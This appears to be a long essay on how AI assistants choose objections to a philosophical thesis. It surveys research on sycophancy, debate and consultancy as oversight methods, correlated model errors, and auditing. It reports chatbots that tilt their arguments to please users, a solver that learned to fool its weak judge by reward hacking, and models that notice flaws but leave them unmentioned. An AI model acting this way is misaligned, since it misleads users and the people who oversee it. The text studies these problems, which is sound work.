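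An assistant that tends to please its users would raise A with Ines and B with Paul. Suppose, in the odds arithmetic used earlier, that Ines starts at 80% and Paul at 20%, and that a serious objection counts 4 to 1 and a dismissible one 1.2 to 1. Ines ends at 77% and Paul at 6%, which widens the gap between them from 60 points to 71. Raising B with Ines and C with Paul would leave them at 50% and 17%, only 33 points apart. An auditor might still approve of raising A with Ines, because it is the most famous objection.

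The rule "raise whatever this person will take seriously" unsettles Ines but reinforces Paul's view, even though it sounds fair. A balance safeguard makes the assistant object to the thesis, which Paul already rejects. To challenge him, the assistant would have to object to his own view.

### How people judge mixed evidence

Two people can draw opposite lessons from the same balanced material, even if nobody has fitted it to them. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the classic experiment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one showing that the death penalty deters murder and one showing that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers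 varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method couldn't explain the results.

Students saw each study's result first, then its method, some criticisms and replies to them. They rated how well the researchers had conducted it, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, later gave the same kind of material to 118 people online. The average ratings were:

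| Study being rated | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Finds deterrence (1979) | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Finds no deterrence (1979) | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Finds deterrence (replication) | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Finds no deterrence (replication) | 0.78 | 2.25 |

Both times, each side thought the study that agreed with it was the better one. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

When the students in 1979 had seen only a study's result, both sides said their opinions had moved in the direction it supported. Once they had read the details and criticisms, supporters said that even the study finding no deterrence had made them more supportive, and opponents said that even the study finding deterrence had made them more opposed. An assistant that presents an objection along with its weaknesses may likewise give unsympathetic readers what they need to reject it.

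Whether opinions move apart is much less certain. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation on the death penalty when people reported how their own opinions had changed. But people are poor judges of how much their opinions have changed, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after has found polarisation. They also point out that the original experiment had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, beliefs followed the evidence on both sides. Among people with moderate views, each study that found a deterrent effect raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about 0.24.

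Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent. They distinguished it from a neutral person's move to a moderate position, which we would expect of a newcomer to population ethics who has just read both sides.

Balanced material can entrench a view, but usually in a weak sense. Readers judge the arguments against their view to be poor and feel confirmed, even if their measured opinions have barely changed. If the assistant has also picked an objection they would find poor, they have even less reason to reconsider.

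### How far models adapt to the user

A model can adapt to a user's politics without being told to. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some questions were matched and differed only in loaded wording, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Other questions had a political premise built in, or were neutral but came with a short biography of the user.

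Loaded wording moved every model towards the side that uses it, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Premises moved answers by 1.14 points, though some of that shift may be the model agreeing with the premise rather than changing its position on the policy. Wording alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

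Biographies changed the answers mainly when they stated the user's politics. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had small, inconsistent effects.

Chatbots can adapt to a user's politics even when the user doesn't state them. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with various political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts.

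These results seem to conflict with Cheon's finding that sceptical users didn't push three small models into false balance on settled science. The models, topics and measures all differed, so the conflict may not be real. Models may also be harder to sway on established facts than on contested policies, although the vaccine conversations are some evidence against this. Population ethics is closer to the contested policies. One user might ask about "giving more people the chance to live" and another about "crowding more people onto the planet", and each phrase suggests which answer the user would welcome.

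### What agreeable assistants do to opinions

The studies above measured a model's stance but not its choice of arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured the arguments and what people did afterwards. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and which public policies to support. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

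The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% predicted that it would move those choices further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot offered enough useful information to outweigh its bias, and accuracy improved on the tasks that had right answers.

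In the more sycophantic version, the difference rose from 29 points to 59. The chatbot also did less to bring people together, though it didn't leave them significantly further apart than no chat did. The extra instructions also increased flattery, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the choice of arguments.

In three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*) found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. One-sided presentation of facts accounted for the effect on attitudes, whereas validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. If the same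 is true of objections, removing an assistant's compliments would do little good if it still chose objections to suit the user.

These chatbots were designed to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the same research found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, which makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Ordinary assistants do lean towards their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* also reports this, finding that across 11 models, assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. But a moderate lean may not be enough to make opinions more extreme when the assistant also tells people things they didn't know.

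People can become overconfident without being biased themselves. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) imagine a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, *h*\*, receives a piece of evidence, *d*, and updates by Bayes' rule.

An impartial source draws evidence *d* from the way the world really is, while a sycophantic source draws it from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution we would expect if the user's hypothesis *h*\* were true. A user who mistakes the sycophantic source for an impartial one becomes surer of *h*\* with each piece of evidence, whether or not *h*\* is true. Averaged over many such users, each hypothesis keeps its initial share of belief, so the group learns nothing even though its members become more certain.

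They tested this with 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each round, participants guessed the rule and the chatbot gave them another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list | 29.5% |
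| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed guesses, and it raised confidence about as much. Sequences chosen without regard to the user's guess worked better than sequences chosen to contradict it. More people dropped out of the random group, and a number puzzle is very different from an ethical question. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about fitting objections to a user's view at all, even to challenge it.

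Users' impressions are an unreliable guide to which arguments have influenced them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults discuss subjects such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5, which argued for or against a position regardless of the participant's own view. People rated the model as more persuasive, competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion, but their opinions changed more when it disagreed.

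No group skipped the conversation, so some of that change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a milder one next time. The ratings are still a warning that designers who ask users which objections they found persuasive, and then show more of those, could end up selecting the objections that fit what users already believe.

### Who gives way to an objection

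A profile could also reveal which users are easily persuaded. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave two well-known moral dilemmas to 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. In one, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In the other, you can save them only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. After answering, each participant read aloud a ChatGPT argument against their answer.

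| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed their answer | Older adults who reversed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | 23.21% | 39.19% |
| Pushing the man | 32.14% | 40.54% |

The age difference in reversals fell just short of statistical significance, though older adults' ratings shifted significantly further in the first dilemma. Age may not be the cause, because 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group. In the second dilemma, older adults who reversed their answers tended to score lower on cognitive tests.

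People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it in both dilemmas, and people who were less confident were more likely to do so in the first. General trust in AI didn't predict reversals in either. An assistant may therefore better predict whether an objection will change the user's mind by first asking "How sure are you?" than by asking whether the user trusts AI. It could use the answer to be gentle with hesitant users or to press them.

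The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway. Every counterargument opposed the participant's answer, so the experiment can't show whether fitting counterarguments to the person made them more effective.

Arguments for both sides can give some protection even when they aren't fitted to the user. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and an artificial language with help from a model that was right three-quarters of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group was no more accurate overall, but it deferred to the model less and did better on the questions the model got wrong.

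In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, is a likely reason. Someone who checks an objection that an assistant has dismissed may likewise find mostly reasons to agree with the assistant.

### The missing experiment

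Nobody seems to have tested personalised selection of objections directly. There is good evidence that models adapt their stance to users and raise more arguments for the side a user favours, and some evidence that one-sided facts make attitudes more extreme. It is only an inference that a model would also pick the particular objection a user can dismiss, and that dismissing it makes users surer of their view.

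To test this directly, researchers would first ask people how convincing they find many considerations related to population ethics, without mentioning the total view. They would use the answers to predict which objections each person will dismiss. Weeks later, everyone would read the same defence of the total view, followed by an objection the person should find easy to dismiss, one they should take seriously, or one drawn at random. If people given the easily dismissed objections ended up surer than those given random ones, the fitting would be responsible. The researchers would need people on both sides, because the same rule has opposite effects on Ines and Paul.

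### Why personalise at all

An objection given to every user may not suit a particular one. If the assistant gives everyone the Repugnant Conclusion, Ines gets an objection she has already answered, and she may reasonably conclude that the assistant has nothing new to offer her. A good tutor would ask why she accepts the total view and then question that reason. If her reason is that a good life makes the world better, B addresses it directly. Refusing to personalise would rule out this kind of teaching.

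de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, make a more ambitious proposal. They start from the theory that people are better at criticising other people's arguments than their own, so one-sided thinking does little harm in a group whose members disagree. They suggest that people first work out a position alone, then use a language model to express it clearly, and only then have the model raise counterarguments to prepare them for a discussion with other people. The model shouldn't act as the judge.

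The proposal is untested, and many people who ask an assistant about ethics have no discussion to go to afterwards. But the order seems sensible because it lets the user state their reasons before the model can influence them. The assistant can then respond to what the user wrote instead of guessing what someone like them would accept.

### Three rules compared

Giving everyone the same objections is the easiest rule to audit. Users can compare the objections they received, and the assistant can't tailor its choice to please anyone. Fortune (2025) quotes Cen, one of the researchers behind an MIT study of chatbots' answers about an election, recommending something similar for politics, starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation develop from there. But the same objection can affect users differently. In the example, raising B with both users lowers Ines's confidence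 by 30 points and Paul's by 14.

A second rule fixes the objections but adapts the wording, so that an economist and a nurse get the same objection with different illustrations. This makes the objection easier to follow, but a model could still give Ines a weak version and Paul a vivid one. The designer should also fix the objection's central case and reasoning, so that only the vocabulary and illustrations vary.

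The third rule allows full personalisation but shows the user the profile behind it. An assistant might write, "I chose this objection because you said you distrust intuitions about large numbers," and let the user correct the profile or switch it off. This reveals a tilt the user would otherwise miss, but it may not undo the harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses a theoretical model of an AI whose objective combines accuracy with pleasing the person it advises. In the model, people who don't understand this objective mistake the accommodation for information. Even people who understand it, and can discount the predictable tilt, learn less because the advice depends less on the facts.

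Users could also choose profile settings that keep them comfortable. Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Many users may therefore want an assistant that is fairly agreeable but not fawning.

The second rule is probably the best default. The assistant would give everyone the same core objections, explained in terms they can follow, and could then add an objection to the user's own stated reasons. Ines would get the question she had never considered. The assistant could also challenge Paul, because the added objection can be to his view instead of to the total view. The added objection should never replace a core one.

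A user can check whether an assistant is fitting its objections to them by asking the same question in a new conversation, with memory switched off, and claiming to hold the opposite view. It is harmless if the two answers use different illustrations. But if the objections to the user's real view are noticeably stronger in the second answer, the first was fitted to please them.

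## Giving the objection to a second AI

An assistant that objects to its own case has little reason to object well. An obvious remedy is to have a second model write the objection and reward it for opposing the first. But if the reward depends on lowering the reader's confidence in the total view, the second model has an incentive to skip the measurement objection and describe the Repugnant Conclusion vividly.

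### One author for both sides

In early work, one model argued both sides. In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, for example, ChatGPT wrote the cases for and against each claim. Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. Some groups saw a single ChatGPT explanation instead of the two cases, and the table divides the claims by whether that explanation gave the right answer.

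| What users read | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's cases for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |

ChatGPT wrote both cases, so it controlled how convincing each one was, and users' verdicts often depended on that. Sometimes it invented a fact for the wrong side. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins, while its case against the claim correctly put him fifth.

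At other times the model abandoned one side and argued for the same answer in both cases. Users gave this as 26.9% of the reasons for their verdicts. It was useful for factual claims, since a model's inability to argue for a claim is a hint that the claim is false. If an assistant's case against the total view ended by endorsing that view, readers might likewise infer that the critics' position is weak, although the cause could be a habit of the model.

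An AI that writes both the argument and the objection can also prepare a defence against that objection in advance. Splitting the work between two conversations removes that advantage, but the opposing AI still needs an incentive to argue well, such as an instruction to win or training that rewards winning.

### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

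Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge may question the AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept an assistant's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. It also cites an earlier finding that many judges reached the wrong answer because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

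Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate between two AIs with consultancy by one, using questions about science-fiction stories. The AIs could read the stories and the judges couldn't, but a tool showed the judges which quotations were genuine. People answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A persuasive AI is therefore less likely to mislead a judge if it faces a skilled opponent, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

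### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played every debater and every consultant, with access to scientific sources. Each consultant argued for the right answer half the time.

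| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream participants finished 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, and the 4.7-point gap between their final scores was not statistically significant.

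Consultancy did the most harm when participants started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In those sessions, mainstream participants kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Across all their sessions, mainstream participants went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

Debate also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy. People were still overconfident after debates, especially when they felt most certain.

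The comparison probably makes debate look better than it is, because a consultant that is wrong half the time is much less reliable than most assistants are on factual questions. It may be more realistic for philosophy, because an assistant will defend the total view or its rivals on request, and at least one of those defences must have a false conclusion.

### People and weaker models as judges

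In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and several AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each general topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would then judge two statements about American policy on them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements, each taking three short turns.

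People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group had started ten points lower, so some of its gain may be a return towards chance. The nine-point gap between the two final scores is a more cautious estimate of how much debate helped.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Even so, a designer can't safely have a small model judge the debate and report the winner so that users don't have to read it.

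Human judges aren't fully reliable either, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found when they showed that people's cognitive biases can undermine debate.

### Two models with the same blind spots

A second AI asked to raise objections may miss the same ones as the first, because models from different companies tend to use the same narrow range of arguments and make many of the same mistakes.

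Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Replacing both debaters with newer models is therefore unlikely to make them more independent.

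*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average pairwise correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If two equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging 2/(1 + *r*) independent forecasts. Two of these models are therefore worth about 1.1 independent forecasters, while two people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 1.7.

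Similar arithmetic applies to missing objections. Suppose each of two models has a 40% chance of missing a good objection to the total view. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time. With a correlation of *r*, the figure is

$$0.4^2 + r \times 0.4 \times 0.6$$

which is about 34% when *r* is 0.77. The second model would then barely help. Missed objections may overlap less than forecasting errors do, particularly if one model has instructions to attack the thesis, but nobody seems to have measured this.

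Debates between copies of one model helped people in both the COVID-19 and the 2026 experiments, but the researchers supplied the statements each copy defended. An AI opposing the total view has to find the objection itself, and a blind spot it shares with the first AI does the most harm at that step.

### An opponent that has to disagree

A model that must oppose every thesis will also oppose true ones. If the assistant explains that humans are warming the planet, a second model required to object will produce the false balance that newspapers spent years trying to get rid of. Training can make this worse by teaching the second model to win arguments whether or not it is right.

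*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

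In preliminary runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem, even though many of the solutions it attacked must have been correct. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they note that the limit also stopped the critic from making subtler points. An objector trained on readers' reactions could similarly learn to make every philosophical thesis look refuted.

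A designer can instead let the critic agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems, using five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model. The stronger model proposed an answer, then acted as critic and either endorsed or disputed it, and the weaker model judged the answer. The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers.

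In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less once it had the critic's response. People might also check less when they consult a second AI, treating its disagreement as another opinion to weigh when they should be examining its argument.

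An opponent that is free to agree can also steer readers in a new way. If both models lean towards the total view, the opponent may endorse the defence, and readers will think the defence has survived an independent check. Whether a question is open should therefore be decided outside both models, for instance by surveying experts. The opponent would then have to object unless the question was settled.

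### When the better debater wins

Two debaters can be equally free to speak and still be badly matched. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates when both sides argued simultaneously. The models argued both sides of each question, so o3 didn't win by getting the easier positions. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whichever spoke second.

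The researchers had first asked each model every question several times, in different wordings, to find out which answer it usually gave. Models were more persuasive when they defended that answer than when they argued against it, so two copies of one model may not be evenly matched. If a model usually favours the total view, the copy defending that view has an advantage over the copy attacking it, but the debate will look fair to readers.

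When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those against a model's usual answer as clearer and more relevant. An auditor who grades each side's arguments separately might therefore conclude that the attacking copy argued better, even though it was losing the debates.

Designers can check for a mismatch in skill by having the debaters swap sides. If the same model wins both times, its skill is deciding the result. A position that wins whoever defends it may be stronger, but the judge may also have favoured it from the start. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same position about 85% of the time across repeated debates on a question, and the researchers suspect that its existing opinions played a large part.

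### Debate without an answer key

The evidence that debate helps comes from questions with known answers. Researchers could tell it helped because more people ended up right. They have no comparable measure for the total view, so if a debate moved readers from 80% confidence to 40%, they couldn't tell whether it had corrected or misled them.

The reason debate works may not apply here either. In the science-fiction experiment, a debater could refute a false claim by quoting the story, but a critic of the total view can't quote anything that settles whether a vast population with barely good lives is better than a small, flourishing one. Both sides can be honest and accurate and still disagree about which intuition to give up.

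Supporters of debate sometimes exclude such questions themselves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained through debate is safe to use for AI research. It covers conceptual and empirical questions but leaves out those that involve value judgements.

Parts of a philosophical dispute do resemble the questions in these experiments. If a defender claims that the total view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, an opponent can show with simple arithmetic that it doesn't. An opponent can also catch a misquotation, or point out that an objection applies equally to rival theories. Debate should help with these errors for the same reasons it helps with factual ones.

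For the remaining disagreements, debate has the more modest use of making readers' conclusions depend less on one model's choice of objection. Researchers could test this without knowing whether the total view is true. They would show everyone the same defence, followed by an objection from the assistant that wrote it, a separate AI opponent or a human critic. They would then compare these readers' conclusions with those of a group that had seen good versions of all the main objections. The best source would be the one whose readers' conclusions came closest to that group's. The moral-dilemma debates can't answer this question because they had no human judges.

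### When a second source is worth its cost

A second AI costs money and takes up the reader's time. Participants in the COVID-19 experiment spent about 11 minutes on each claim, far longer than most people will give an ordinary question. But a full debate may not be necessary. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique provided most of the benefit and that further rounds made no measurable difference. An answer followed by one separate critique therefore seems a sensible starting point, although their tasks had checkable answers and a contested philosophical objection may need at least one reply.

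The expense of running a second AI is easiest to justify when the question is open, the answer argues for one side, and the user can't check the conclusion. It is hard to justify when the question has a settled answer or the user only wants to know what the total view is.

How independent the second source needs to be depends on what might go wrong with the first:

| Source of the objection | What it helps with | What it doesn't fix |
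|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new conversation, with instructions to oppose | A model going easy on a case it has just made | The model's own blind spots and leanings |
| Another company's model | Habits peculiar to one company's models | Blind spots that most models share |
| A human critic's published text | The narrow range of arguments that models use | Poor selection of the text |

None of these helps if an operator wants to steer users and also chooses the second AI and writes its instructions. An operator that tells its assistant to raise only the measurement objection can tell the second AI to do the same. The two would then look independent even though the operator controlled both. Users are better protected if they choose the second AI themselves, or if someone outside the company can inspect both sets of instructions.

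For a famous thesis, objections written by people may be both the most independent and the easiest to obtain. Philosophers have been writing objections to the total view for decades, and an assistant can quote one or link to an encyclopedia entry. But these sources can take longer to read. In the fact-checking experiment, people took about two and a half minutes per claim with Wikipedia passages, compared with one minute for a single ChatGPT explanation. A second AI is more useful for a new or obscure thesis that no human critic has written about yet.

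Users can get a rough second opinion by pasting the assistant's argument into another company's assistant and asking for the best objection to it. If the second assistant tends to please its users, leaving out where the argument came from and whether they agree with it gives it fewer clues about which answer they want.

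## Auditing whether the objections are the strongest available

An auditor can't tell from an assistant's answer about the total view whether a better objection was available. To find out, the auditor needs a reference pool, a list of known objections to the thesis compiled independently of the model under audit. Kim, Chang and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to produce the same few arguments, so other models are a poor source for the list.

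### A procedure for the audit

1. Choose the theses before seeing any of the model's answers. They should be open questions from several areas of philosophy, so that one subject the model handles badly doesn't decide the result.
2. Build a pool for each thesis. Take objections from encyclopedias, survey articles and journals, then ask specialists who reject the thesis which objections they consider most serious. Merge duplicates, so that two wordings of the Repugnant Conclusion count once.
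3. Have judges rank each pool. An editor first rewrites every objection at a similar length and without names, so that Parfit's reputation doesn't affect the ranking. Judges then see two objections at a time and say which should do more to lower a careful newcomer's confidence in the thesis. Twelve objections make 66 pairs, which several judges can share. The judges should include people who accept the thesis and people who reject it, and none of them should know which objections the model raised.
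4. Collect the model's objections under ordinary use. Ask what a user would ask, keep the operator's normal instructions, and repeat each question in new conversations, because the model may raise a different objection each time.
5. Match each objection to the pool. Two people do this separately and then settle their differences. If an objection matches nothing, send it to the judges with the others, since it may be new and good.
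6. Score coverage (how much of the pool the model raises over all its answers), rank (where its objections stand in the judges' order) and quality of statement (whether it gives the objection's central case and reasoning). Report the scores separately, or a well-written minor objection will make up for a missing major one.
7. In new conversations, ask the model directly for the strongest objection to each thesis. Then show it the objection it originally raised next to the judges' favourite, and ask which is stronger.

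Matching objections to a fixed list has a precedent in software. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) judged critiques partly by whether they caught a particular bug that a contractor had inserted into a program and described. Longer critiques were more likely to contain invented problems and nitpicks, so an auditor shouldn't reward a model for the number of objections it makes.

A model can also easily sound critical. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review statistical claims, and the models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. The researchers therefore counted a review as successful only if it identified the specific flaw.

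### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 40 theses with 12 ranked objections each, and the model supplies one objection per thesis. Choosing at random from the pool would produce one of the top three objections a quarter of the time, or 10 times in 40. The model does so only 4 times. The probability that random choice would do this badly or worse is

$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.25^{k}\, 0.75^{40-k} \approx 0.016$$

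or about 1.6%. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation.

A smaller audit could easily have missed this. With 10 theses, a model choosing objections at random would have a 5.6% chance of missing the top three every time, so even a model that never raised a strong objection would be hard to distinguish from one choosing at random. The calculation also assumes the theses are independent. If ten of them are versions of one moral theory and the model gives the same objection to each, the audit contains fewer than 40 separate tests. The auditor also has to settle on "top three" in advance, because trying several cut-offs and reporting the most striking result would make the 1.6% meaningless.

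Random choice is also a low standard. A model that scored 10 would pass this test but still give most readers a second-rate objection. An assistant that claims to raise the strongest objection should score much closer to 40.

### Avoidance or habit

The model may be avoiding strong objections, perhaps because its training favoured coherent answers and a strong objection weakens the case it has just made. Or it may tend to give common objections, which happen to rank low for these theses.

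To compare these explanations, the auditor can count how often each objection appears in textbooks and encyclopedias, and mark the three most common for each thesis. Suppose a model with the habit picks one of those three at random. If a tenth of the common objections are also in the judges' top three, the habit alone would produce 4 hits on average, which is what the model scored. If a third of them are, it would produce about 13, and a model would score 4 or lower less than once in a thousand audits. Avoidance would then be the more plausible explanation.

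Another test is to ask the model to attack the thesis without first defending it. If the model raises common objections out of habit, it should still raise them here, but if it was leaving out stronger objections to protect its defence, those should now appear.

If the objections do improve, the model may have overlooked the stronger ones at first rather than avoided them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out safety-critical signals when given a narrow task, though they would otherwise report them. A model asked to defend the total view might similarly overlook the Repugnant Conclusion. The auditor can check by having the model list objections before it writes the defence. If it lists strong ones and still raises a weak one in the answer, it didn't overlook them.

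### Flaws that models detect but don't mention

The last step of the audit, asking the model directly, builds on research at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to answer questions, judge whether an answer was flawed, and write critiques of it. They wanted to know whether a model that can recognize a poor answer can also show a person what is wrong with it.

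They measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and then choosing between them in two ways. One way was to keep the answer that the model itself judged less likely to be flawed. The other was to have the model critique both answers and keep the one with the less serious valid criticism, as judged by people or, for puzzles, by a program that knew the solution. The gap between detection and critique is

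$$\text{gap} = Q_{\text{detection}} - Q_{\text{critique}}$$

where each *Q* is the average quality of the answers kept. A positive gap suggests that the model can detect problems that its critiques leave out.

The gap was positive for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. On summaries, it was about the same for large and small models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that the models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

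A model can also detect a poor answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has flaws. Similarly, a model might rate a defence of the total view as poor because it reads like a hurried student essay, without being able to name an objection. The negative gaps are less surprising than they look, because the critiques were checked by people or the program, while detection had no such help.

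These models are now very old, but later research has found similar gaps. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, gave 15 models mathematics problems that contained contradictions or faulty steps. They compared how often each model pointed out the fault unprompted with how often it did so when told to check for errors. Four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Unprompted | Told to check |
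|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

o4-mini did better than the other three models when told to check, but it reported almost nothing unprompted. An audit that used only direct questions would have ranked it first.

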